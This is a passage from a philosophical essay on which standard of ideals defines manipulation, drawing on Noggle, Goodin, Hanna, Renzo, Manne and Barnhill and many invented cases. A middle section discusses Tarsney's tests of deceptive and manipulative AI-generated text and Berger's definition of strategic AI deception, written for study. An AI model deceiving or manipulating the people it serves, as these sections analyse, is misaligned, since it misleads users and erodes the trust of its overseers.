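On the target-ideals reading, the standard is what the targets consider ideal for themselves. Egon's victims want their beliefs to be true and their fears to match real dangers, and he is a manipulator because he frustrates both wishes whenever it suits him. The manipulator's view of what is ideal for the targets is irrelevant, so it doesn't matter that Egon's view is absurd or that Maria has no such view.

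This reading also gives better results in the case of the racist school principal. Assuming his student wants to think clearly, he moves her away from her own ideal when he speaks to her in a way that prevents this, and toward it when he lapses into teaching her well. In his 1996 paper, Noggle explained the wrong of manipulation by the aims that people have as rational and moral agents, and on this reading the definition refers to aims the target actually has. Whether someone has made the target too angry depends on her own view of how much anger an insult deserves, so nobody needs to settle how much it really deserves.

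### Goodin's test

The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed an early account similar to this reading in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980). He defined manipulation as power exercised deceptively and "against the putative will of its objects". Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, takes a person's putative will to be the decision she would have made without the manipulation. So a candidate who hides his support for an unpopular policy manipulates the voters who would otherwise have chosen someone else.

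A putative will is not quite an ideal. In the first section's notation, Goodin's test is whether the manipulator has moved the target from *s*₀, the state she would otherwise have been in. On the target-ideals reading, the question is whether he has moved her further from *I*, the state she thinks she should be in. Suppose a campaigner lies to a voter about a rival she was never going to support. The lie doesn't change her decision, so on Goodin's test he hasn't manipulated her. On the target-ideals reading he has, because she now believes something false and doesn't want false beliefs.

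Goodin needs the deception condition because honest persuasion also gets people to decide differently. But manipulation need not be deceptive. Noggle's example is the "Daisy" advertisement from Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign. It showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice-over insinuated that Johnson's opponent, Barry Goldwater, was likely to start a nuclear war. The advertisement appealed to fear openly. An ideal-deviation account can drop the deception condition and count the advertisement as manipulative if it made a viewer more afraid of Goldwater than she thought she should be. The distinction between manipulation and persuasion then depends only on her ideals, so it matters a great deal which of them count.

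### Ideals the target has and ideals she should have

Fischer and Illies (2018), in *Modulated feelings*, object that Noggle's notion of an ideal is ambiguous between the ideals a person actually has and the ideals he should have. Noggle meant neither, but it is worth asking which of the two matters on the target-ideals reading. Fischer and Illies raise the objection because Noggle thinks manipulation degrades people. They ask why it would degrade someone to be manipulated into acting on good ideals that he should have but doesn't, since this may make him a better moral agent.

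Fischer and Illies describe a canteen that makes healthy food attractive by the same means that another canteen uses to sell fast food, and they call both manipulation. In their theory, manipulation changes how emotionally attractive an option is while leaving the person free to refuse it. On the target-ideals reading, the verdict depends on the diner. The healthy canteen helps a diner who is trying to eat better, but it manipulates one who thinks lunch should only be a pleasure. If the standard were the ideals the second diner *should* have, and he should care more about his health, the canteen would be helping him too. But that standard would be objective rather than based on the ideals he holds.

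Defenders of the target-ideals reading can therefore base the standard on either the ideals the target holds now or those she would hold under better conditions.

### The ideals the target now holds

Werner objects that the reading misses manipulators who exploit weaknesses the target already has, such as irrational guilt or submissiveness. He refers to the philosopher Thomas Hill, who asks in *Servility and self-respect* (2012, first published in 1973) whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance. Hill says that something seems morally defective about a submissive housewife, yet other people seem to have no right to complain if she sacrifices only her own interests.

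Suppose a woman believes that a good wife wants what her husband wants and should be ashamed when she doesn't. She mentions that she might take a job. Her husband, who likes having his dinner cooked, sighs and looks wounded until she feels ashamed and drops the idea. He knew she would react this way, and he privately finds her shame ridiculous. But by her own standard she is now just as she should be, so on this version he hasn't manipulated her. Guilt Trip gets the same verdict if Janice thinks that a daughter who frightens her parents should feel terrible. Just as the manipulator-ideals reading excused manipulators who were selfish enough, this version excuses those whose targets are submissive enough, though submissive people probably need the protection most.

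The husband plays on shame that he finds ridiculous to get his dinner cooked, which is at least as clear a case of manipulation as Guilt Trip. A defender could say that he exploits his wife without manipulating her, though denying manipulation is more plausible for some other kinds of deference. A nun who has thought hard about her vow of obedience, for example, might resent the suggestion that her abbess manipulates her by reminding her of it.

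The defender has a better reply for the guilt-ridden person than for the submissive one, although Werner mentions them together. An irrationally guilt-ridden man may fully accept that guilt should be proportionate to wrongdoing but see wrongdoing everywhere. If the standard is the general norm he accepts, not the way he applies it, then someone who adds to his guilt is leading him away from his own ideal. But somebody else then has to judge how much guilt would be proportionate, so the standard is no longer entirely his. This reply fails for the submissive wife, because deference is itself the general norm she accepts.

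Two invented cases show that the difficulty isn't limited to vulnerable people. In one, a bigot thinks he ought to despise immigrants. A colleague shows him accurate crime figures, answers his objections and tells him she is trying to change his mind. Over some weeks his contempt fades. If the ideal he held when they started talking is the standard, she has manipulated him, because his emotions are now further from that ideal, even though she only argued with him honestly.

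The obvious reply, which is right about many bigots, is that the bigot has other ideals as well. He probably thinks his beliefs should be true, so if his contempt depends on a false belief about crime, he should by his own standards want to be rid of both. The reply fails for a bigot who regards doubt as weakness and thinks he should keep his contempt whatever the evidence.

Another option is to exempt honest argument from the definition, but that exemption seems too narrow. If the colleague instead invites him to dinner with her immigrant neighbours and he finds that he likes them, she doesn't seem to have manipulated him. Exempting everything that isn't deceptive would cover the dinner, but it would also exempt open guilt trips and nagging.

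In the other case, a manipulator first changes the target's ideals and then acts in line with the new ones. When a woman meets her boyfriend, she thinks that people in love should keep their own friends. He spends the first year telling her, warmly and often, that real couples need nobody else, and she comes to agree. In the second year he makes her feel guilty whenever she sees anyone but him. Her guilt now fits her own ideal, so nothing he does that year counts as manipulation. The first year does count, because he was moving her away from the ideal she began with, but the colleague's honest argument with the bigot counts for the same reason.

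We could count the boyfriend's influence in the second year as manipulation by judging it against the ideals the woman had when they met. But by that rule, anyone who encourages the reformed bigot to be kind to his neighbours ten years later is manipulating him. If we instead judge all the influence by the ideals people end up with, neither the colleague nor the boyfriend counts as a manipulator. So no choice of date separates the two cases. They differ because the bigot changed his ideals after seeing evidence that he was free to dispute, while the woman changed hers under a year of pressure from someone who stood to gain from the change.

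### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

The second version of the reading is meant to allow for this. Its standard is what the target would endorse if she were better informed and had time to think. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) develops a test of this kind for AI-generated text. The test covers beliefs and choices but not emotions, so fear and guilt matter only through their effects on what people believe and do.

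On Tarsney's definition, a statement is *deceptive* with respect to a question if it tends to move the addressee's beliefs about that question further from the beliefs she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is *manipulative* with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions when

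- she has received all the available information relevant to the question or choice, and
- she has had enough time to deliberate, given how difficult it is.

Available information means what humanity as a whole has access to, such as records on the public internet. Tarsney deliberately keeps the conditions modest. The person has seen this information, but she doesn't have unlimited time, and he doesn't assume that she reasons well or has drawn the right conclusions from it.

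She *endorses* what she would regard, from that better position, as appropriate for herself in her actual circumstances. This usually matches what she would do there, but not always. For example, someone choosing a pension should perhaps compare several funds before signing. A fully informed version of her would not need to compare them, but could still advise her to do so.

For a yes-or-no question, distance is the difference between two probabilities. In an invented example, a voter thinks it 60% likely that a tax plan would cost her money, but she would settle on 70% under semi-ideal conditions. A leaflet is deceptive if it lowers her estimate to 50% or raises it to 95%, because either change moves her further from 70% than she was before. A leaflet that raises it to 75% is not deceptive, because it moves her closer. For choices, Tarsney compares the option she chooses after a statement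 with the one she would have chosen without it. The statement is manipulative if, under semi-ideal conditions, she would regard the new option as worse.

Tarsney applies this test to AI partly because the ordinary concepts require a deceiver to have beliefs and intentions. It is controversial whether AI systems have any, but their effects on people can be dangerous either way. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the same problem for trickery accounts, which focus on intention and so have trouble with an AI that is itself manipulative rather than someone's tool. Tarsney also thinks that AI needs stricter rules than people do. People tolerate a car manufacturer that advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. They have learned to expect this from one another, and their abilities are roughly equal, which limits how much anyone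 gains by it. An AI system could do the same in far greater volume, perhaps more skilfully, and to people who have come to trust it.

Tarsney chooses the addressee's own standard because he worries about paternalism. An AI that aimed at objectively justified beliefs might conceal evidence about vaccine side effects so that people correctly believe that vaccines are generally safe. One that aimed at people's objective good might exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise. Deciding when such conduct is benign requires controversial judgements about rationality and the good. Tarsney argues that, in practice, permitting it would mean training AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

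Tarsney's own test may not exclude the vaccine case. Suppose a man would conclude, after reading everything and thinking it over, that vaccines are generally safe. An AI that tells him about their benefits but leaves out the side effects moves him toward the belief he would endorse, so it doesn't deceive him about general safety. It may deceive him about side effects, but only if it changes what he believes about them, and if he had never thought about them, the omission changes nothing. Noggle's 1996 rule against keeping quiet about something relevant handles this better. Tarsney deliberately judges influence by its outcome rather than its process, since he sees nothing wrong with simply believing a trustworthy adviser. But many people would object to an adviser who hid things from them, even if they agreed with the conclusion.

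In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Berger (2026) objects to definitions like Tarsney's that leave out the speaker's state of mind. Berger argues that they group strategic deception with simpler and less dangerous kinds, and give researchers little idea which internal mechanisms to look for. For example, an AI that repeats an error from its training data can be deceptive on Tarsney's test. Berger's definition instead requires the system to have something that functions as a desire for the other party to believe a claim, and something that functions as a belief that the claim is false. This is a reason to add a condition about the speaker, at least when the concern is an AI that schemes. It isn't a reason to reject the addressee's standard for judging the effect, although Berger's own criterion is whether the belief is false, not whether the addressee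 would endorse it.

### From an idealised target to an objective standard

Semi-ideal conditions deal with some of the counterexamples. If the bigot's contempt depends on false crime figures, he would probably endorse less of it after seeing accurate ones, so the account no longer counts his colleague as manipulating him. Janice's guilt may no longer excuse Mike if she would think it excessive after a few quiet days and a look at the safety record of Brazilian resorts.

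The semi-ideal test still has trouble with other cases. A bigot who explains away every figure would endorse his contempt under semi-ideal conditions too, because Tarsney doesn't assume that people reason well. The submissive wife may have read a lot about marriage and thought about it for years, and still believe that she should defer. In the second year, the woman with the possessive boyfriend brings the ideals he gave her into the semi-ideal conditions, and more information about couples might not change them. The test could identify what he said in the first year as manipulative if she would have rejected it by her own standards after proper thought, but someone would have to apply the test that year.

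One can keep adding conditions until the cases come out right.

| Condition | Case it deals with | What someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| She has the available relevant information | A bigot who has seen only false crime figures | Which information is relevant |
| She has enough time to deliberate | Guilt that would fade after a few days | How much time the question needs |
| She reasons well | A bigot who explains away the evidence | What counts as good reasoning |
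| Her ideals do not result from pressure | The submissive wife, if others trained her to defer, and the woman with the possessive boyfriend | Which ways of acquiring ideals are distorting |
| Her ideals are decent | A bigot who is informed, consistent and nobody's victim | What is really good |

Tarsney adopts the conditions about information and time but rejects the one about good reasoning. He does so because he thinks the test should not depend on controversial judgements about rationality or values, and that it should be feasible to put people in at least roughly the required conditions and find out what they think. He does not discuss the conditions about pressure and decency.

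Under each condition, someone other than the target makes part of the judgement. The bigot who explains away evidence may have his own theory of good reasoning, on which official statistics count for nothing. If his theory applies, the requirement to reason well does not help, and if the correct theory applies, the standard is partly objective. The condition about pressure raises a similar problem, because nobody chooses her first ideals. A woman raised to be independent did not choose that ideal any more than the submissive wife chose deference. Saying that only one of these upbringings was distorting requires a view about which ideals are good for people, or at least which ways of teaching them are acceptable. If the target's ideals must also be decent, they no longer set the standard.

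Without that last condition, an idealised standard can still differ from an objective one. Two people who knew all the facts and reasoned perfectly might value different things, one preferring safety and the other adventure, so their idealised ideals would differ. An objective account could accept this too, if what is good for people depends partly on what they are like. The informed and consistent bigot is a harder case. A defender of the idealised standard has to accept that leading him out of his contempt is manipulation, or else make the controversial claim that enough information and reflection would lead everyone to decent values. If that claim were true, the idealised and objective standards would agree about him, but only because his actual ideals would no longer affect the result.

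Tarsney's two conditions still require some judgement on the target's behalf, because someone has to decide which information is relevant. Noggle found no decision procedure for this, and presenting everything would bury the relevant facts. The restriction to publicly available information causes a different problem, since no public record shows whether Karen's friends really talk about her behind her back. She could read every public record and still believe Joe. This matters less for the political messages and advertisements that Tarsney mostly has in mind than for manipulation between people who know each other.

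### What the influencer has to know

Noggle rejected the target's ideals as the standard because influencers often don't know them. How serious this problem is depends on the version of this standard. If the standard is what the target now thinks, the influencer has to know what she considers ideal for herself on this occasion, not just her general outlook. He can often ask her, but she may have no settled answer, and there isn't always time to ask.

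Asking the target isn't enough if the standard is what she *would* endorse, since she may not know that herself. The influencer has to predict it. People tend to assume that others would agree with them if they were better informed, so his prediction may largely reflect his own opinions. He would then be applying the manipulator-ideals reading while believing he was deferring to her. An AI uncertain of its overseers' values could make the same mistake. If the standard also excludes ideals that result from pressure, he needs to know how she came to hold her ideals as well.

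A statement can be deceptive on Tarsney's test even if the speaker knows nothing about the addressee, but developers who want to train an AI not to make such statements need a way to measure their effects. In the method Tarsney describes, developers would compare what people believe and choose before and after seeing the AI's output with what they endorse in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. They would have to repeat this for many people and many questions. He estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and concludes that the method isn't realistic at scale because developers can easily produce new variants of a model.

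He suggests training separate "defensive systems" to detect misleading statements and add context to them. Developers could reward such a system when its effects on people's beliefs and choices match the observed results of sustained inquiry. They might need to collect those results only once per generation of AI systems. The results would show how people tend to respond, which fits a definition about what statements *tend* to do, but not what any particular person would endorse.

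A speaker doesn't always need to know what the other person would end up believing. Tarsney argues that it is generally easier to lead people toward their semi-ideal beliefs than away from them, because there is a natural way to do it, by giving them the relevant information and time to reflect. The bigot's colleague can do that without predicting what he will conclude. But she has to include the facts that don't help her case, because true but one-sided facts can take him further from the view he would reach after seeing all the facts.

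## Objective ideals as the standard

Jason Hanna's "Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences" (2015) defends the objective-ideals reading, on which the standard is what is in fact ideal for the target. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". Typically the target ends up acting on bad reasons, or ignoring or playing down considerations that matter.

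On this definition, a manipulator has to use the non-rational means intentionally, but she doesn't have to intend or even notice the damage to the target's deliberation. The restriction to non-rational means also answers Dunstan's argument that an objective standard is absurd because it would make the physicians who taught the theory of the four humours manipulators. A teacher who explains what he believes and why is using rational means, even if his theory is wrong. But the restriction may also exclude some lies. A swindler who poses as a police officer gives his victim what looks like a good reason to withdraw her savings, and it isn't obvious that this is a non-rational means. Hanna can call this another type of manipulation, but then his definition is incomplete.

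Hanna's wording also refers to the actual effect of the influence, while the formula in the first section refers to the effect the manipulator expects. Suppose the right amount of anger for Jones is 3, and Smith tries to raise it from 2 to 5 but only raises it to 3. By the formula, Smith acted manipulatively, but on Hanna's wording he at most tried to.

### The racist candidate and the tone of voice

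Noggle held that we can't accuse a sincere racist of manipulation for stirring up racial fears. Hanna discusses a racist candidate, and Werner cites the example as a reason to doubt Noggle's verdict even when the racist addresses people he regards as his own. Suppose the candidate's advertisements combine menacing faces with ominous music, and he sincerely thinks voters should be as frightened as the advertisements make them. On Noggle's account he is only counselling them by non-rational means, whereas on Hanna's he manipulates them, because the people in the pictures are no danger and the voters are now choosing out of baseless fear.

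Hanna's verdict seems better because the candidate's music, unlike a rumour, gives voters nothing they could check. But the two accounts differ on this case only if the candidate, like the sincere advertiser, thinks everything he shows is relevant.

Hanna's other case is a tone of voice meant to stop someone thinking for herself. Noggle can agree that using it is usually manipulation, because most people who do so know they are making the other person think less well. But on his account, Werner's racist principal doesn't manipulate his student, because he considers unthinking obedience ideal for that student. On Hanna's account he does, because the student reasons worse whatever the principal thinks of it. Contempt for someone's mind doesn't seem like a defence against the charge of manipulating her.

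The objective reading also does well with cases that caused trouble for the other two. On this reading, Egon doesn't manipulate anyone by being kind, and the principal doesn't manipulate his student by teaching her well, since neither harms anyone's thinking. The husband who plays on his submissive wife's shame does manipulate her, because there is nothing shameful about wanting a job. The possessive boyfriend manipulates his girlfriend in both years. The colleague who invites the bigot to dinner doesn't manipulate him, because his contempt for her neighbours was never warranted. But these verdicts are easy to accept partly because most readers already agree about the moral questions in these cases.

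### Sunstein on welfare and Renzo on reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The Ethics of Influence* (2016) alongside Hanna for the objective reading. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* traces the central objection to manipulation to a version of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people know what is in their best interests and should have a chance to decide without being manipulated. From the standpoint of welfare, the paper treats the norm against manipulation as a rule of thumb that generally works well but can lead to serious errors, at least when the manipulator is well informed and cares about the person choosing.

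On this view, manipulation can lead people to good choices as well as bad ones. *Defining Manipulation* (2025), apparently from Sunstein's book of that year, describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, and says that no single definition covers every variety. But if the standard concerns how people choose as well as what they choose, the two can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon who tells a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate, because some evidence suggests that patients are then more likely to agree to it. Suppose the operation is right for this patient, and the fatality rate would have frightened him out of it. The surgeon has improved his decision by getting him to respond to wording that has no bearing on whether he should have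 the operation.

Defenders of such "nudges" reply that the surgeon has to put one figure first, so the wording would have influenced the patient anyway. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded subway train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door, which isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. On the objective reading, the surgeon can better defend himself by saying that he pushed the patient in the right direction. Hanna uses his account this way to defend most of the preference-shaping nudges that Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler favour.

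The philosopher Massimo Renzo pays more attention to how people reach a decision. In "Why Manipulation Is Wrong" (2025), Renzo says that manipulating people means intentionally interfering with their efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Renzo also says that manipulators exploit the target's rational faculties rather than bypass them.

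The second way of falling short matters in Guilt Trip. Suppose Janice can't afford Brazil, so she has good reason to cancel. She cancels, though, because Mike made her feel terrible about frightening her parents, and that isn't what makes cancelling a good idea. On Renzo's account, he may have manipulated her into making the right choice, whereas if we looked only at her decision, we would have to say that he helped her.

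Renzo's definition is also stricter than Hanna's in requiring the manipulator to act *in order to* make the target fall short. The sincere racist candidate thinks he is helping voters see a danger, so he probably doesn't count as a manipulator under this definition. Someone can therefore believe in objective reasons and still agree with Noggle that this candidate is not a manipulator.

### Sincere but mistaken advisers

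Hanna's account has no such requirement about the influencer's aim, which leads to the most obvious objection to it. Suppose a health visitor tells new parents frightening stories so that they will follow advice about how babies should sleep. All the experts agree with the advice, and the parents would too if they read the research. Ten years later, new studies show that the advice was dangerous. On the objective reading, she was manipulating the parents all along, since she used fear to lead them away from what was in fact best. If the studies had instead confirmed the advice, the same reading would count her stories as counselling.

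Hanna, who denies that manipulation has to be culpable, can reply that the health visitor manipulated the parents but isn't to blame for it. A man can embarrass his host without meaning to or being careless, but "manipulate" doesn't seem to work like "embarrass". If the parents heard about the new studies, they would probably say that she had misinformed them and be surprised to hear anyone call her manipulative.

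Kate Manne offers some support for Hanna's reply in "Non-Machiavellian Manipulation and the Opacity of Motive" (2014). Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels have neglected her. It seems plausible that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty without being aware of it. Klenk cites Manne's chapter, along with work by Marcia Baron, as an argument that people can manipulate unintentionally or at least unconsciously.

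Manne had already separated manipulative behaviour from Machiavellian behaviour in what appears to be an earlier draft, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*. The draft is unsigned, but the programme of a 2012 workshop called *Manipulation* lists a talk of that title under her name. She uses "Machiavellian" for behaviour with dark and ulterior motives, which manipulative behaviour need not have. Her main example is the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's lives to make them happier, and whom Manne finds creepy. She also says that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but that people can act intentionally without being fully aware of what they are doing. People who are called manipulative tend to swear that they aren't, and often they are deceiving themselves.

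This is good evidence against the view that manipulators always know what they are doing, as is Dunstan's story of Joe. It is much weaker support for Hanna's verdict on the health visitor. Joan is unaware of her motive, but she has one, and it explains why the presents are manipulative. Amélie means well, but she knows that she is secretly steering people. The health visitor has no hidden motive. The draft even counts against calling her a manipulator, because Manne suggests there that people act manipulatively only when they are in a manipulative frame of mind, which she describes as seeing others as one's playthings. She also suggests that an action can resemble manipulation without being manipulation.

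A defender of objective ideals could instead measure influence against the best evidence available at the time. The health visitor would then not be a manipulator, because the evidence supported her advice, but the racist candidate still would be, because the evidence never supported his fears. This standard is objective in that it doesn't depend on what either party believes. It still counts some innocent people as manipulators, such as a woman who grew up in an isolated sect and passes on its fears to her children in good faith. But that is less surprising than calling the health visitor a manipulator, and it is easier to accept that such a woman manipulates her children without being to blame.

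### When both people agree about the ideal

Werner raises the related objection that, if the standard is objective, one person can manipulate another by moving him toward what they both sincerely consider ideal, perhaps even after serious reflection. Suppose a widower and his sister have thought about grief for years and agree that it should be over within a month. He asks her to tease him out of his sadness if it lasts longer, and she does. If they are wrong, and he should still be grieving, then on the objective reading she is manipulating him, even though he asked her to do it and would thank her afterwards.

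Hanna can again say that the sister isn't to blame, but calling her a manipulator would be strange even if she were blameless. A better reply is that the brother's request changes what she is doing. Manne notes in a draft that horror films use every available trick to frighten people, and suggests that this is harmless at least partly because the audience has chosen to be frightened. If willingness matters in this way, the sister isn't a manipulator. But a defender who gives this reply has made the objective standard depend partly on the target's will.

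A defender might use Manne's theory of well-being to build the target's will into what is objectively good. On her "veto power" view, things like love and pleasure are good for people only if they are willing to have them and to get them in that way. If a woman doesn't want her friends to find her a partner, they can't benefit her by doing it secretly, however happy the couple would be. This explains why well-meant meddling can lead people away from their good. It doesn't fully explain the sister's innocence, because willingness is necessary but not sufficient for something to be good for a person, so if a month of grief really is too short, the brother's consent doesn't make it long enough.

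Something can also be wrong even when the two people agree. In a variant of the submissive wife case, the husband sincerely shares his wife's view that she should be ashamed of wanting a job, and he makes her feel ashamed. Some readers will think that he is still manipulating her, and others that they are both victims of the same bad upbringing. The second description seems at least as good, since he treats her in the way they both think is right. But readers who prefer the first description have a reason to keep the objective standard, because neither of the other readings implies that he is manipulating her.

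### Whether there is a standard to find

Noggle doubted that there are objective standards for relevance and emotions, because reasonable people disagree about them. But disagreement doesn't show that there is no standard, since people also disagree about the causes of wars. Even if no exact amount of anger is correct, some amounts may be clearly wrong. If anger anywhere from 2 to 4 on some scale is a fitting response to an insult, then raising someone's anger from 2 to 4 isn't manipulative, but raising it to 9 is. A range like this would settle the racist candidate's case and probably Guilt Trip, but leave many everyday disputes without an answer. That may be acceptable, because people often can't agree on whether a sigh at the dinner table was manipulative.

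Moral disagreement is a greater difficulty than vagueness. In her draft, Manne discusses laws in some American states that require women to view an ultrasound and hear a description of the fetus before an abortion. She considers the laws manipulative, although the image is accurate. On the objective reading, whether they are manipulative depends on whether the guilt and hesitation they are meant to cause are fitting, and so partly on whether abortion is wrong. Opponents of abortion could accept Manne's definition of manipulation and reach the opposite verdict. Her own explanation is that the information is meant to change a decision the woman has already made, not to help her make one. People can assess that explanation without settling the ethics of abortion.

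People who claim to apply an objective standard may also end up applying their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sarah Skwire's criticism of *Phishing for Phools* (2015), in which the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe various sales practices as manipulative. Skwire thinks they do so because consumers' choices seem irrational to the two economists, and she accuses them of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not this is fair to Akerlof and Shiller, it is easy to see a choice one wouldn't make, assume that it is a bad one, and conclude that somebody must have manipulated the person who made it. This is a reason to distrust quick judgements about what the correct standard requires, though it doesn't show that there is no such standard.

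### Which reasons count

Hanna needs to say what makes deliberation worse, and Renzo needs to say which reasons people should respond to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there are many notions of reason, including objective, subjective, procedural, moral and prudential ones, and that accounts of this kind are difficult to evaluate until their defenders choose among these notions.

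The encyclopedia's case of a captured terrorist, Tonya, shows how much depends on whose ideals set the standard. She has hidden a bomb in a city and intends to keep quiet until it explodes. An FBI interrogator, Irving, wants her to reveal where it is. Suppose he gets her to tell him by playing on her fears.

| Reasons that set the standard | What Tonya should do | Does Irving lead her away from it? |
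|---|---|---|
| Moral | Tell him | No |
| Prudential, if telling earns her a shorter sentence | Tell him | No |
| Prudential, if her comrades will kill her for telling | Keep quiet | Yes |
| Subjective, given her belief in her cause | Keep quiet | Yes |
| Procedural | Whatever she would decide by thinking clearly | Yes, if fear prevents her from thinking clearly |

The encyclopedia uses a case like this to show that clearly manipulative behaviour can be justified. If that description is right, a standard based on moral reasons alone gives the wrong verdict, because it implies that Irving isn't manipulating Tonya. Renzo's point about wrong reasons helps, since Tonya tells Irving where the bomb is out of fear, not because people will die. A standard based on subjective reasons gives the right verdict, but it would depend on what Tonya believes, which would bring it close to the target's ideals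 again.

Procedural reasons fit Hanna's talk of deliberation best, and they would explain why using a tone of voice to stop someone thinking is manipulative. But a firefighter may also use a tone of voice to stop people thinking, so that they leave a burning building at once, and calling her a manipulator seems wrong. To avoid calling her one, a defender has to say that thinking well sometimes means obeying without reflection, and then someone has to judge when it does. The defender can say that the racist principal's opinion about this is false, but needs a theory of good deliberation to explain why.

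### Objective truth without objective emotions

A more modest version would make only some of the ideals objective. Werner thinks Noggle was open to this, although Noggle didn't pursue it, perhaps because it would have complicated the account. The natural division is between truth and emotional fit. Whether a belief is true would be objective, while how angry or guilty someone should be would depend on somebody's judgement.

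This partial objectivism covers more cases than it might seem to, because moving one lever is enough for manipulation. Iago makes Othello jealous, but he also makes him believe falsely that Desdemona is unfaithful, so we can call this manipulation without a theory of how jealous a husband should be. Partial objectivism also makes Egon a manipulator whenever he lies, as Dunstan's suggestion about Casanova does. If the racist candidate's advertisements lead voters to believe false things about immigrants, he manipulates them even if there is no correct amount of fear. Partial objectivism can also handle the cases of Skinner and Christ, since what each of them saw reason to do is a matter of fact.

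But partial objectivism doesn't settle cases that need not involve a false belief, such as Hansel's sulking, Paul's attempt to make Peter angry with Mary, and the principal's tone of voice. Someone's ideals still have to set the standard there. If we use the manipulator's, the account again implies that the principal isn't manipulating anyone. If we use the target's, it implies the same about anyone who plays on a submissive wife's shame.

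Partial objectivism does not clear the health visitor of manipulation either, because what she told the parents about their babies was false, and truth is the one ideal the view keeps fully objective. She still counts as a manipulator unless the definition also depends on what she believed or what the evidence supported.

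## Combined standards and the cases that no choice of ideals settles

Each of the three readings fails on cases that another handles well, so some philosophers have combined them. Werner expects combined accounts to fit our intuitions better than pure ones, but he points out that their defenders must also define any objective notion they add, such as self-interest, and explain why the combination makes moral sense.

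### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Barnhill's draft keeps the manipulator's ideals as the standard and narrows Noggle's account in other ways. In one of her cases, Mike secretly gives Janice the drug ecstasy, which makes her agreeable enough to cancel her trip. Barnhill doesn't think this is manipulation, so she requires the influence to act "directly" on beliefs, desires or emotions. She admits that the word is imprecise, since it also has to cover a home seller who bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will encourage visitors to make an offer. She then excludes lying and intimidation outright and concedes that this may look ad hoc. She keeps Noggle's standard even though his argument from the parallel with lying is much weaker if lying isn't manipulation.

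Barnhill's main amendment comes from a series of fictional cases about President George W. Bush, inspired by a passage in the journalist Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side*. In these cases, Bush is unsure whether to approve torture, illegal wiretapping and the invasion of Iraq. In one, Vice President Dick Cheney flatters him as a man with the courage to make tough decisions, and Bush, who is insecure about his toughness, approves the policies. Barnhill calls this manipulation. In another, the political adviser Karl Rove tells Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush approves the policies for that reason. Barnhill thinks Rove is only giving him information and advice. But invading a country to win an election is excessively self-interested, and she stipulates that Rove thinks so too. Noggle's account therefore implies that Rove is manipulating Bush.

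Barnhill regards the re-election case as the reverse of Guilt Trip. Janice feels too much guilt and gives up something she wants, while Bush feels too little and pursues his own advantage too eagerly. Barnhill thinks influence can be manipulative even when it benefits the person influenced. In her example, a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient by flirting with him until he takes his heart medicine. She also considers making an exception only for influence that increases someone's self-interested motivation, but she describes a case that raises a problem for this. Rove motivates Bush, a Yale graduate who feels intense competitive malice toward Princeton graduates, by reminding him that his likely opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill thinks Rove is manipulating Bush if the malice is a hot emotion that Bush can't fully control, but not if it is cold and controlled. The exception wouldn't cover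 the cold version, because malice is not the same thing as self-interest.

Barnhill's explanation is that controlled rivalry usually serves people's interests and uncontrolled malice usually doesn't. She therefore requires the target to fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in the target's self-interest. In another case, Rove is a turncoat who secretly works for Bush's opponent. He stirs up Bush's cold malice before a debate because voters will notice it and turn against Bush. This seems manipulative, so she also counts ways of falling short that are likely to be against the target's interests in the present context.

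| Case | What moves the target | Typically against his interests? | Likely to be against them here? | Barnhill's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-election | Excessive self-interest | No | No | Not manipulation |
| Hot malice | Malice he can't control | Yes | Yes | Manipulation |
| Cold malice | Malice he controls | No | No | Not manipulation |
| Turncoat | Malice he controls | No | Yes | Manipulation |
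| Medicine | A nurse's flirting | Yes | No | Manipulation |

With the clause, the manipulator-ideals reading no longer implies that Werner's racist principal manipulates his student by teaching her well, because learning is typically in her interest, whatever he thinks. The clause doesn't help with Egon, because his victims never fall short of his ideals.

But there may be a simpler explanation of the re-election case. Rove tells Bush something true about his prospects, and Bush acts out of his own selfishness. Suppose instead that a lawyer wants a man to cheat his sister out of an inheritance. For weeks she talks to him about yachts and tells him that only fools share, until he is greedier than she thinks anyone should be. He cheats his sister, gets away with it and enjoys the money. If that sort of greed is typically in a person's interest, the lawyer hasn't manipulated him on Barnhill's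 definition, which seems wrong. Barnhill could reply that greed usually makes people miserable, but the same may be true of the ambition that Rove appeals to.

The draft also doesn't specify whose view of the target's interests counts. Suppose a loyal Rove stirs up Bush's cold malice because he mistakenly believes that voters will admire it. If the standard is what is actually likely to harm Bush, then Rove is a manipulator because he misjudged the voters, much as the health visitor was because she relied on bad research. If the standard is what Rove thinks is likely to harm Bush, then it again excuses influencers with strange ideas about other people's interests.

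### A definition without an owner

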